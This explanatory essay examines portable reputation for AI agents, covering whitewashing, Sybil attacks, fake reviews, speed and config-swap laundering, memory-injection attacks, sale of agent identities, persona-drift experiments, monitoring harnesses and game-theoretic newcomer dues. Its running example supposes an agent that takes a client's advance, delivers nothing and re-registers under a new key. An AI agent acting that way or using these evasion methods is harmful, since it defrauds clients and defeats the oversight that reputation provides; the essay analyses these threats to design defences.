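# Portable reputation for AI agents and the problem of discarded identities

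## How reputation works and how a new identity escapes it

A reputation system collects reports on how people or firms behaved in past dealings and shows those reports to strangers deciding whether to deal with them. The auction site eBay made the idea familiar by letting the two traders comment on each other after a sale, so that later traders could read the comments before sending money. Developers are now building similar systems for AI agents, which have begun to sell services, buy data and hire one another.

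An *agent* is an AI system that acts, trades or takes on tasks with some independence. Its *principal* is the person or organisation that runs it and can be held answerable for it. Strangers usually see only the agent's *identifier*, not its principal or software. An identifier may be a name, an account or a cryptographic key (a number that lets anyone check that the same holder signed all the agent's messages). Its *reputation record* is the stored history of its dealings, from which a platform may compute a score. The *relying party* is the person, company or other agent that reads the record and decides whether to deal with the agent.

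An agent's record usually stays on the platform where the agent earned it. *Portable reputation* is a record that other platforms can also read and use. It is an open question whether an agent's reputation should follow one persistent identity across all platforms. The question is hard because a record is useful only while it stays with whoever earned it, and switching to a new key, which takes almost no effort, leaves the old record behind.

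### Informing and deterring

Reputation has two roles, which Jurca and Faltings (2007) illustrate with a web service and a barber in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*. Some web services are better than others because their hardware and algorithms differ, but each service runs every customer's request through the same program, so any difference between its customers' results is due to chance. Old ratings therefore estimate what the next customer will get. Jurca and Faltings call this the signalling role.

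A barber has to take care each time a client comes in. The client pays for the shave whether or not it is done carefully, so a barber who looks only at today's takings works fast and sloppily to fit in more customers. The prospect of bad reports and lost trade discourages this. Ratings therefore play a sanctioning role, deterring misconduct because future business depends on them.

An AI agent resembles both the web service and the barber. An agent that translates contracts is like the web service as long as the same model operates under its key. But its principal can switch to a cheaper model, use less computing time on each job, or have the agent keep a client's deposit, and these choices are like the barber's. Deterrence has to work on whoever makes these choices and collects the income, which will normally be the principal.

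When a principal drops an agent's identifier, relying parties lose what they knew about the agent. Deterrence fails even before an identifier is dropped, because a principal who can abandon a bad record without penalty has little reason to avoid earning one.

### The 201st job

Suppose an agent does bookkeeping for small firms through an online marketplace. It completes 200 paid jobs under one key, and the clients rate it well. The 201st client pays a large sum in advance. The agent takes the money, delivers nothing, and stops using the key. A day later, a bookkeeping agent signs up with a new key and no history. It runs on the same model for the same principal.

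*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) uses the term "traitors" for attackers who behave honestly until they have built up a good reputation and then exploit it. The principal need not have planned the theft from the start, since job 201 may just have been the first one big enough to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that a good record brings in more work, which is a reason to protect it, but that the extra work also puts more of other people's money within reach, which is a reason to exploit it.

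The thief may not have to change keys. On a platform that shows a plain average, one complaint and 200 good reports still give a score above 99 per cent. Hoffman and colleagues warn that formulas like this, which give old conduct as much weight as new, let a cheat keep a high score for some time after the cheating starts. The key becomes a liability once relying parties read the complaint or the platform bans the account.

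*Whitewashing* is abandoning an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one. People did this long before AI agents could. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the case of a woman who joined an online eating-disorder group with a false story. When the group found her out, she moved to one for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another. The paper also describes a partial safeguard at eBay, which let traders change their names but carried their old comments over to the new name. A trader could still escape the comments by registering again with a new email address.

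Whitewashing works because nobody can tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner. Feldman and Chuang (2005) argue in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* that, without some limit on new identities, a system may have to penalise every newcomer to penalise the whitewashers. This worse treatment of identifiers without a history is called the *newcomer penalty*, or dues. In the bookkeeping example, it might mean lower fees, or no payment in advance, for the first few dozen jobs.

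In a *Sybil attack*, one party runs many identifiers at once and passes them off as independent. Suppose that in the week after the theft the principal registers fifty more keys, uses them to hire the new bookkeeping agent for invented jobs, and leaves a glowing review from each. The new agent then has a history by the weekend. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat starting afresh and phantom feedback from fake identities as separate threats that call for separate defences. Dues are a burden to a whitewasher, but a much lighter one to a party that can manufacture a history, because its new identifiers don't look new for long.

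The literature uses "whitewashing" and "Sybil attack" inconsistently. Hoffman and colleagues use "whitewashing" for any tactic that repairs a damaged reputation, with or without a new identifier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned, at one point counts creating new identities to escape a bad reputation as a Sybil attack. Narrower definitions are more useful here, with whitewashing meaning the use of one identifier after another and a Sybil attack meaning the use of many at the same time.

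The story has a third possible ending, in which the agent takes the money and never comes back. This is plain exit. It involves no new identifier, and a more persistent identity would do little to prevent it, because a principal who is leaving the market has no future business to lose. Friedman and Resnick keep the problem out of their own model by assuming that players don't know in advance when they will leave. They mention one remedy from the economist Steven Tadelis: if owners can privately sell a good name on the way out, they have a reason to keep it good until the end. (For a relying party that is a mixed blessing, since the name then belongs to somebody else.)

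Just after a theft, the cheated client can't tell whether the agent has left for good (exit) or will return under a new identity (whitewashing), because the old key goes unused in both cases. One remedy for both is a *stake*, a deposit that the platform holds and ties to an identifier. Confiscating the stake after proven misconduct is called *slashing*. It penalizes the agent even if the agent never returns, provided that the deposit is large enough relative to what the agent can steal. Gatta and colleagues note a drawback, which is that staking also ties up the funds of honest agents.

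### What changes when the seller is software

Human sellers can do everything in the example. Friedman and Resnick wrote in 2001 that the internet had reduced a change of identity, which offline might involve governments and cosmetic surgery, to a few keystrokes. With agents, a script can do the typing, and Gatta and colleagues note that running and coordinating many identities can also be automated.

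Copying matters at least as much. A human bookkeeper with ten false names can still do only one person's work. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that an agent's capabilities can be duplicated at almost no cost. Every new key can therefore have a fully skilled agent behind it, and all the copies can work at the same time. According to *AI Identity* (2026), nobody can enforce a rule of one running instance per agent without binding the instance to particular hardware.

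Histories are easy to fake for the same reason. Reid and colleagues sketch a hypothetical case in which an agent registers many identities that vouch for one another. Another agent, checking the record before a deal, finds what looks like a popular supplier with many independent customers. Each step needs only software that can register accounts and write plausible text, and such software already exists.

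In the early days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered agents far outnumbered their owners. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of a database it found exposed in January 2026, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple loop, and the site couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI at all. Moltbook was a discussion forum with a points system, so this is weak evidence about markets where agents handle money. Running 88 agents is also not in itself a Sybil attack. A firm might honestly run thousands, such as one for each customer. It becomes deceptive when the owner presents them as strangers to each other, so a platform can't solve the problem just by banning large fleets.

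A large marketplace for human sellers can ask for a verified bank card or business papers, and it can suspend the account or go to court. But an agent may have no verified owner, and this is normal on permissionless systems, which anyone can join without approval. One such system is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the standard's contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026.

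*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes the result as an accountability vacuum, in which swarms of cloned agents can evade reputation systems because there is no legal entity to hold liable. This slightly overstates the problem, because although the agent itself has no legal personality, a person or company usually started it and collects the proceeds. The difficulty is finding them. Reid and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the lack of anyone with the standing to issue identities to all agents. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody does so for an agent that runs on its owner's machine. Such an agent can cheat and then present itself as a different agent in the next deal.

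### One record everywhere, or one for each platform

If marketplaces keep separate records, the bookkeeping agent can keep its old key and move to a second marketplace, where nobody has seen the complaint. A shared record prevents this. It also lets the honest agent bring its record of 200 good jobs to the second marketplace instead of being treated as a beginner. Sharing should also strengthen deterrence. Jurca and Faltings observe that sharing reputation across a large population greatly amplifies its effect, because more future income then depends on each deal. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) makes the same case for agents, arguing that a portable, authenticated identity makes past conduct hard to escape, while easily replaced identities and scores that stay on one platform make past conduct matter less.

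When reputation is portable, though, holders will take good records to the next platform and leave bad ones behind. Two technical standards make records portable. A *decentralized identifier* (DID) is an identifier that its holder controls with a cryptographic key, without a single issuing company. A *verifiable credential* is a statement about someone, signed by its issuer, that a third party can check. One marketplace could sign a credential stating that a DID had completed 200 jobs, and another could verify the signature without contacting the first. Reid and colleagues judge these standards mature but see no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. Neither standard by itself stops one principal from holding fifty DIDs and showing only the one with the best record.

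A bad record can follow someone only if there is some limit on starting over under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick propose once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, or, in plainer terms, *once-per-person identifiers*. Each person can get only one such pseudonym in a given setting, and it need not reveal who they are. For AI agents, the "person" would have to be the principal, because software is too easy to copy.

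There are decent reasons to keep records separate. Friedman and Resnick list people who benefit when what they do in one place doesn't affect them in another: whistle-blowers, political dissidents, patients with stigmatised diseases, and shoppers who don't want their purchases discussed. An agent acts for somebody, and a complete record of its dealings could reveal much about that person's life or business. False reports would also follow an agent between platforms. Hoffman and colleagues note that in high-value markets even a small amount of negative feedback can badly damage a trader, and with a single record the trader has no second platform on which to recover. They also warn that a central authority for reputation can become a single point of failure. Finally, a record from one kind of work may not be relevant to another, as 200 well-kept sets of accounts are weak evidence that an agent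 can negotiate a lease.

Portable reputation also increases the temptation that Gatta and colleagues describe. An agent whose record is accepted in every marketplace can steal more money. It would also lose more future business by stealing, but it is not clear in advance whether that loss would outweigh the gain.

As an intermediate option, Friedman and Resnick propose issuing one identifier for each "arena", but they leave open how wide an arena should be. If several support groups declare themselves a single arena, a malicious visitor can disrupt one group and then be excluded from the rest, but the groups cannot see that visitor's conduct on a chess site. For agents, an arena could be one marketplace, all bookkeeping services, or every platform that handles payments.

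## What an agent's record is attached to

Clients filed 200 good reports under the bookkeeping agent's key, but a language model did the work, following a prompt, using certain tools and notes from earlier jobs, and running on computing time that a principal paid for. Any of these could change before job 201 while the rest stayed the same, so the designer of a register has to decide which of them the record describes.

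What to attach a record to depends on whether the record is meant mainly to inform, as with the web service, or to deter, as with the barber. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) points out that a consultant's results depend on both skill and effort, neither of which the buyer can see. A human consultant supplies both, but an agent's skill comes mostly from the model and its setup, while the choices that need deterring are mostly the principal's, so a single score mixes the two.

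### Five candidates

A valid signature shows that the signer holds the same key as last month's signer. That alone doesn't predict how well an agent will keep books, and the key is only an index for finding reports about it. The link between the agent and its reports breaks when another party gets the key or the same party uses it for a different agent. It can also break without any wrongdoing, because companies replace keys when they change the firm that stores them. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion on an Ethereum forum suggests attaching the history to the agent's registry number and the principal's mandate, so that it survives a change of key.

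A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, predict its general ability and typical mistakes, since a model that misreads a tax rule will probably misread it for everyone. But they are a poor guide to any particular agent. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites an index in which most AI agents run on just three model families, so a record for each model would lump honest and dishonest firms together. It also cites an experiment in which assigning a persona raised the toxicity of a model's output up to sixfold, with no change to the weights.

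The whole configuration is the model plus its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its tools and its memory. These parts together produce the agent's behaviour, so the configuration is the best predictor of how the agent will do its next job, but it changes often. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) lists five layers at which a long-running agent can change: pretraining, later alignment training, the agent's account of itself, its memory, and adjustments to its weights. If every new memory makes a new configuration, the agent starts its second job with a different configuration from its first, and no configuration ever builds up a history.

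A running copy of an agent is one process doing one stretch of work. Its record matters during a long job, since a copy that has made an error may build on that error. After the job ends, the record predicts little. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) points out that some agents exist for only seconds. A client's rating of such a copy would arrive after it had gone.

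An agent's principal can replace anything else the record might be attached to, and it keeps the agent's income. If the platform can verify the principal's identity, the principal's record predicts whether it will honour a refund or disclose a change of model. The record is a weaker predictor of quality, because a careful firm can still launch a bad agent. It also stops predicting the firm's conduct when somebody else takes control of the firm.

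Research on how AI systems understand themselves suggests further boundaries. *Models differ in identity propensities* lists six, including all the copies running at once and a model family across its versions. According to Hu and colleagues, Douglas and colleagues found in experiments that changing which boundary a model identifies with altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. The list omits the principal, although a relying party needs to know who will pay for a mistake. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and can split up as needed. Under that approach, a register could keep separate records for different purposes.

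### Upgrades, copies and stolen keys

The table shows where a record ends up after four kinds of change, depending on what it follows.

| Record follows | Model upgraded, same key | Agent copied 1,000 times | Key stolen | Identity sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Stays, though behaviour may differ | Covers all copies that share the key | Goes to the thief | Goes to the buyer |
| Model weights | Ends | Covers all copies, and unrelated agents on the same model | Stays with the model | Stays with the model |
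| Configuration | Ends | Covers all copies until their memories diverge | Stays with the original setup | Continues if the buyer changes nothing |
| Running copy | Ends | Covers one copy | Stays with the original copy | Continues until the copy stops |
| Principal | Stays | Covers all copies | Stays with the victim | Stays with the seller |

Upgrades are the most common of these changes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and encouraged dangerous ideas. OpenAI traced the behaviour to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, but the product kept the same name. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's new model gets one job in ten wrong. After 50 jobs on that model, 45 of them good, a plain average over the agent's whole record gives 245 out of 250, or 98 per cent, while the next client's real chance of a good result is 90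 per cent. Giving recent jobs more weight narrows the gap, but only after several clients have had bad work.

Hu and colleagues use the term *config-swap laundering* for when an operator swaps an agent's model, prompt or tools but keeps its rating. They note that cloud providers routinely update models without resetting anyone's reputation. Much of the older work on reputation ignored the problem. The Beta Reputation System, one of the standard methods, assumes that a participant's probability of behaving well never changes. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) finds that EigenTrust and PowerTrust, two systems for peer-to-peer networks, also assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with replaced code.

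Copying does less harm to the information in a record. A thousand copies of one configuration should behave alike at first, so the 200 reports describe all of them. But a fault that one client discovers is probably present in every copy, and copies that share a key can quickly build up that key's record. Hu and colleagues describe "speed washing", in which an agent builds a good history within hours through many small deals, then exploits it in one large deal.

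Deterrence is harder. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If both are content as long as one of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's misdeeds and hand over her assets to Betty to keep them safe. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. A thousand copies earning money for one principal resemble the second case, because the principal can sacrifice one key and carry on with the other 999, so their ratings should be pooled. Pooling would be unfair if an outsider had made the copies, because the original principal has no control over them. Attackers can imitate a trusted agent by querying it many times, and Hu and colleagues call trading on the resemblance *fork laundering*.

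If someone steals the key, the relying party still sees a valid signature. The thief can use the victim's good reputation, and any complaints go on the victim's record, unless the register has a way to recover the identity. An attacker can also get much of this benefit without the key, by planting text that the agent then treats as an instruction or a memory. Hu and colleagues cite one such attack that inserted false memories with 98.2 per cent success using only ordinary queries. The key, the model and the principal stay the same, so only a record of the full configuration would show the change.

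### Buying a good record

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which firms can sell their names, and their reputations with them. Each firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its past results. Some owners are better than others, but clients can't see which ones are better or when a name changes hands. Under these conditions, there is always an active market for names, and there is no equilibrium (a stable pattern in which nobody gains by acting differently) where only good owners buy good names.

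An example makes the second result less surprising. Suppose clients believed that only competent owners bought good names. They would pay more to anyone who had one, so an incompetent owner could buy a good name and charge the higher price until clients noticed its failures. A competent newcomer has less need to buy a name, since it can earn a good one by working. Names still carry some information. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) presents a later model in which a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure.

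An AI agent can be sold, along with its record, in a routine transaction. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* represents each registered agent as a non-fungible token, a unique digital item that people can trade, and whoever owns the token owns the agent. RNWY, a company with an interest in non-transferable tokens, points out that the feedback stays with the agent's number after a transfer. The registry clears only the agent's payment wallet, so the new owner has to verify one again. A thief could therefore buy an agent with a good record instead of doing months of honest bookkeeping before clients would pay large sums in advance. The purchase is profitable whenever the agent costs less than the thief expects to steal.

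Unlike clients in the 1999 model, clients on a public blockchain can see the token move and discount any reports from before the transfer. But control can change without a transfer. ERC-8217, another Ethereum proposal, allows an agent's identity to be bound to a "master" token. Whoever buys the master token gains control of the agent, while the ERC-8004 ownership record stays the same. Ethernal's *What does it mean to sell an AI agent* describes an arrangement in which the agent's own account holds its token. The people running the agent can then hand their access rights to a buyer without changing the agent's address or history. The seller could also sell the company that owns the token, or hand over the private key, although the buyer would then have to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key.

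*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would make the tokens impossible to transfer. A buyer could still acquire a token indirectly by buying the company or the key that controls it.

A ban on sales would also remove one reason for owners to behave well before they leave, the prospect of selling a good name. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, examined how such a market affects the effort of owners nearing retirement. Other models are less encouraging. Filipovich (2000) found that trade in names failed to improve outcomes in several model economies and could make them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but that this trade may reduce what their reputations earn them while they work. The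 incentive argument seems too weak to justify hidden sales. A register could still allow open sales, showing the date and starting a separate record for the new principal.

### The argument that reputation has nothing to hold

Hu and colleagues reject the idea, implicit so far, that a register could work for agents built on language models if it tracked the right thing, or several things.

1. Reputation is a feedback loop. People observe conduct, the record affects who will deal with the party, and the gain or loss of trade affects what that party does next.
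2. The loop has eight preconditions. The party must persist, and its past must predict its future. It must deal repeatedly with others, and both sides must remember. Others must be able to observe its conduct, a loss of standing must hurt, a new identity must be costly, and onlookers must learn from the punishments they see.
3. Humans roughly meet these conditions because each person has a body that persists, suffers and can't be cheaply copied.
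4. A language model agent is an assemblage of replaceable parts. Its persona can change with a prompt, an operator can erase its memory, and copies cost almost nothing.
5. These properties defeat the preconditions. Replaceable parts and cheap copies mean that nobody can say what persists. Shifting personas make past conduct a poor guide. An agent whose weights stay fixed during use, and whose memory someone can wipe, learns no lasting lesson from punishment.
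6. A score therefore describes a label, while the configuration behind the label determines the behaviour. Hu and colleagues conclude that such scores are "systematically misleading", and that reputation is structurally inapplicable to these agents.

The paper's name refers to dissociative identity disorder, a psychiatric condition in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. The comparison is with giving such a person a credit score when different personalities may have run up different debts.

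The fourth premise is hard to dispute, but it is too weak to support the conclusion. A principal who can replace the model may still leave it unchanged for six months, and the reports from those months are then informative. Hu and colleagues say that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated agents, succeeds because identities persist and configurations stay stable, and that the open web guarantees neither. That is a good reason to distrust a record when nobody can check which configuration produced it, but this is a problem of verification, which better registers might reduce.

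The claim about suffering is even weaker. Deterrence needs a decision-maker who expects to lose something by cheating, and an agent can expect that without remembering an earlier punishment. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already adapt their plans to costs and obstacles, so a penalty can work if it would interfere with the agent's goal and the agent learns of it while working. An operator could describe the penalty in the prompt. This won't help much if the agent's goal ends with the current task, because the agent may not care what happens to its key next week.

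### Whether agents keep an installed identity

Two experiments from 2026 bear on the premise about shifting personas. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) wrote 16 fictional identity profiles, each with a name, a "parent" identity, a mission, values, and a form of address for its collaborator. They installed every profile on three OpenAI model configurations and asked each of the resulting 48 agents 32 test questions, for 1,536 responses in all.

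All 48 agents knew their parent and named it when asked directly. When asked to describe in four sentences who they were and where they came from, only one named it, and 14 gave their own name. The vague wording of that request mattered a lot. In a follow-up with eight profiles, no agent included its name, parent and form of address together when given the vague request, but seven did when the request listed all three.

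The tests of conduct are more relevant to reputation. Agents had to choose between lawful actions according to their declared values, and average grades ranged from 56 to 83 per cent across the models and profile sets. Grades for resisting false records and bogus claims of authority ranged from 53 to 70 per cent. An AI judge gave these grades. A judge from another company rescored half of the responses, and its overall mean was 12.5 percentage points lower, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Zhao and Zhao also didn't test the upgrade case, because they didn't move any running agent to a new model.

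*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) began with an accident in which Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, started to refer to Paul as somebody else after a series of automated status checks. The software had sent Paul's persona instructions to the model only at the start of the session. On every later turn, the model received the conversation history without them.

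Fraile Navarro recreated both arrangements. None of the 20 sessions with the instructions present on every turn failed, while 37 of the 40 without them did, for example by treating Paul as a third party or failing to recognise the chat channel. One automated check was enough to cause the failure, but a rich conversation with a human beforehand prevented it in 20 sessions. The failure could also go unnoticed. Of 18 agents that seemed to have returned to normal, only one still spoke as Paul when asked who was talking, compared with all 17 in the control group. Fraile Navarro adopted this coding of the answers after coders disagreed about the original one, which gave a similar contrast of 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The study covers one model on one software stack.

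A relying party's normal checks would not have revealed the change, since Paul's name, model and principal were all the same. A fingerprint of the stored persona file would also have matched, because the fault lay in what the software sent to the model. The experiment measured self-identification rather than quality of work, and an agent that calls itself Claude instead of Paul may keep books just as well. Losing the instructions would matter more if they included a spending limit.

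Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, explain how tests can miss such a gap. Suppose an agent's identity consists of a name, a role and a spending limit. The text that the model processes contains only the name at the first step, only the role at the second, and only the limit at the third. An examiner who asks about each in turn gets three correct answers, even though the three never guided a decision together. Perrier and Bennett define two persistence scores. The weak score is the share of test periods in which every part of the identity appears at some point, and the strong score is the share in which all the parts appear at the same step. The strong score can never exceed the weak one. A platform that checks an agent only by asking it such questions can measure the weak score at best.

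### Holding the principal to account

If the agent changes too much to have a reputation, its principal could have one instead. Hu and colleagues accept something like this for companies, which they say can have reputations without having bodies because shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. The same explanation applies to any agent whose principal loses money when clients leave.

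They expect this remedy to fail in stages. Today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. As agents delegate to other agents, the human at the top takes the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be no principal, as with abandoned agents that are still running or agents that pay for their own computing from wallets they control.

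Long chains of delegation are a more serious problem for courts than for reputation. A client who stops using a firm after a bad job doesn't have to prove fault, and the lost business gives the firm a reason to choose its subcontractors more carefully. Agents without a principal are an exception, because relying parties can refuse to deal with them or demand a stake but have nobody else to sanction.

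Arbel and colleagues argue that even when an agent has a principal, the principal may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find. A careful principal also can't foresee everything its agent will do, and watching every step would cancel the savings from using the agent. They compare relying on principals alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart when an employee commits murder but could never punish the employee. They want the law to link each action to a human, which they call "thin" identity, and also to sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, which they call "thick" identity.

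Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power, and each of its official acts would need its digital certificate. The AI systems would have reason to guard those resources because they need them for their own goals, and badly run A-corps would go broke. Owners would have to disclose their identities, and according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, every change of ownership would go on a public record, which would expose many of the sales described above. An A-corp could therefore keep its reputation when the AI systems running it are upgraded or copied. However, the claim that these systems would settle into a unit with stable goals is a prediction from economic theory. An owner with a bad record could also still try to found another company.

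### Constraining agents in advance

Hu and colleagues would prefer to rely on what they call harnesses, which constrain agents before harm occurs. Monitoring software would compare each action with the agent's declared specification, and automatic controls would restrict or shut down an agent that departed from it. The researchers would also cryptographically link an agent's identity to its current configuration, so that any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation.

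Monitoring could have stopped the theft on job 201, for instance by blocking withdrawals of client money until the work was delivered. It works best for rules that can be stated in advance, such as a limit on payments. The quality of a set of accounts is harder to check, and the next client will still want to know how earlier clients fared. Harnesses would reduce the need for reputation but not remove it.

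Other proposals also tie the record to more than a key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* combines fingerprints of the agent's algorithm and behaviour with a cryptographic identity and a liable party. Zhang and colleagues link the responsible user, the agent's code and its blockchain identity. Linking these parts could let a relying party see which one has changed.

It is hard to decide which changes to an agent should reset its record, and Hu and colleagues leave this open. If new memories count, every job wipes the record. If only a new model counts, a principal can make an honest agent dishonest by editing its prompt, and the agent keeps its record. If prompt edits count too, a principal whose agent had just cheated could erase the bad reports by changing one line of the prompt, unless the principal's own record survived. Resets also affect honest principals, whose agents become newcomers again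 each time they improve the model. The worse platforms treat newcomers, the longer these principals will put off a useful upgrade.

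## Treating newcomers worse

Suspicion of cheats also falls on honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick describe how someone claiming to be a 15-year-old girl spent months deceiving an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. When the group learned of the deception, many parents stopped posting. Members agreed to give a coordinator information showing that they were parents, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

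The central result of their 2001 paper is that when new names are free, people can still cooperate a good deal if newcomers accept worse treatment for a while, and that no other arrangement does noticeably better. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) still takes this as a premise for networks in which an identity is only a public key.

### The game

In the model, a fixed number of players are active in each period, and the system pairs them at random. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. The table gives one player's payoff.

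| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, so every defection reduces their combined payoff by 1. In the bookkeeping market, an agent defects by keeping an advance payment, and a client defects by refusing to pay for finished work.

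At the end of each period, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives. With α = 0.1, a player stays for an average of 1/α = 10 periods. Players discount future payoffs only by the chance that they will have left before then. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

Players also have a small probability of defecting by mistake when they mean to cooperate, or the reverse. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a backgammon player whose connection drops during a losing game, which looks to the opponent like bad sportsmanship. A few malicious players would have much the same effect.

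The measure of success is the average payoff per player per period. It is 1 if everybody always cooperates and 0 if everybody always defects.

### Punishing only the offender

If nobody can change names, players can cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except a player who broke this rule in the previous period. They defect against that player once.

Breaking the rule earns 1 extra now. The offender remains in the market next period with probability 1 − α, and loses 2 if so. Cheating brings no net gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which means α is at most one half. With α = 0.1, the expected penalty is 1.8 against a gain of 1. Mistakes do little damage because the punishment is brief and falls only on the player who made the mistake. If players err in 1 per cent of their moves, the average payoff is at least 0.98.

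This rule fails when names are free. The cheat registers under a new name before the next period, and everybody cooperates with newcomers. By doing this every period, the cheat avoids the penalty and earns 2 each time instead of 1.

In any system that scores newcomers above known cheats, a cheat can gain by discarding its identity. In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019), a player's record is a count that goes up with each defection, and new players start at zero. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a mechanism in which a new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3 and drops to 1/2 after one false report. These starting points are reasonable if identities are permanent. If new identities were free, an agent at 1/2 could get back to 2/3 by taking one.

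### Punishing everybody

Players who can't identify the cheat can still punish the whole community. Everybody cooperates until the first defection, and then everybody defects forever. A cheat can't escape this by taking a new name, because every name is treated the same. With α = 0.1, a cheat gains 1 once and then loses 1 per period for an expected nine more periods. If nobody ever makes a mistake, everybody cooperates and the average payoff is 1.

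A single mistake ends this, because nobody deliberately cooperates again after the first error. If each of 1,000 players errs once in 1,000 moves on average, the chance of a period without an error is about 37 per cent, and the chance of ten such periods in a row is about 1 in 22,000. A malicious player could also end cooperation for fun.

In a more forgiving version, players return to cooperation after a few periods of punishment. This works only when mistakes are extremely rare. Otherwise, somebody in a large population makes a mistake in almost every period, so there is always a new reason to punish.

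### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make a new name worth less than an old one. A name without a history is a newcomer, and a name that has always followed the rules is a veteran. Newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do veterans. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, but the veteran defects with probability q. The rules call for this defection, so it doesn't count against the veteran. Everybody defects against a name that has broken the rules, so its owner has to start over as a newcomer.

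The dues have to be just large enough to deter cheating. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the calculation goes as follows.

1. A player who cheats gains 1 in the current period.
2. With probability 1 − α, the cheat is still in the market in the next period and returns as a newcomer.
3. The next partner is a veteran with probability 1 − α. That veteran defects with probability q, which costs the cheat 2.
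4. The next partner is another newcomer with probability α. A veteran could have defected against this partner with probability q and earned 1 extra, but the cheat has lost that right.
5. The expected loss is therefore (1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α], which simplifies to q(1 − α)(2 − α).
6. Setting the loss equal to the gain of 1 gives q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

With α = 0.1, q is about 0.58, so veterans cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. A randomly chosen player is a veteran with probability 0.9, meets a newcomer with probability 0.1, and then defects with probability 0.58. Multiplying these probabilities shows that about 5.3 per cent of all moves are defections. Each defection destroys one unit, so the average payoff is about 0.947. In general, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α).

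Over an expected life of ten periods, a player earns about 9.47 units instead of 10, a loss of about 0.53. A newcomer can expect to lose about 1.05 units in the first period, then recover about half of that by collecting dues from later newcomers. Someone who leaves after one period recovers nothing, so dues are hardest on people who only want to stay briefly.

| Share leaving each period (α) | Expected life in periods | Chance that a veteran cheats a newcomer | Average payoff | Lifetime loss per player |
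|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 51% | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 58% | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 76% | 0.857 | 0.57 |

Each player loses about half a unit at any of these rates. But when turnover is high, more of the players at any moment are newcomers being treated worse, so the average payoff falls. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in a different model, where penalising all newcomers seriously harmed performance only when turnover was high.

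Outside the model, dues can mean that newcomers have to go first in a trade, and rarely mean that veterans openly cheat them. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who ship to established buyers at once but wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear. When two strangers met online to trade cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would reciprocate.

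### Why no other arrangement does much better

Penalising newcomers who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful, but penalising them only after a period in which somebody defected would make little difference in a large community. With 1,000 players and a 1 per cent error rate, only about one period in 23,000 would pass without a defection.

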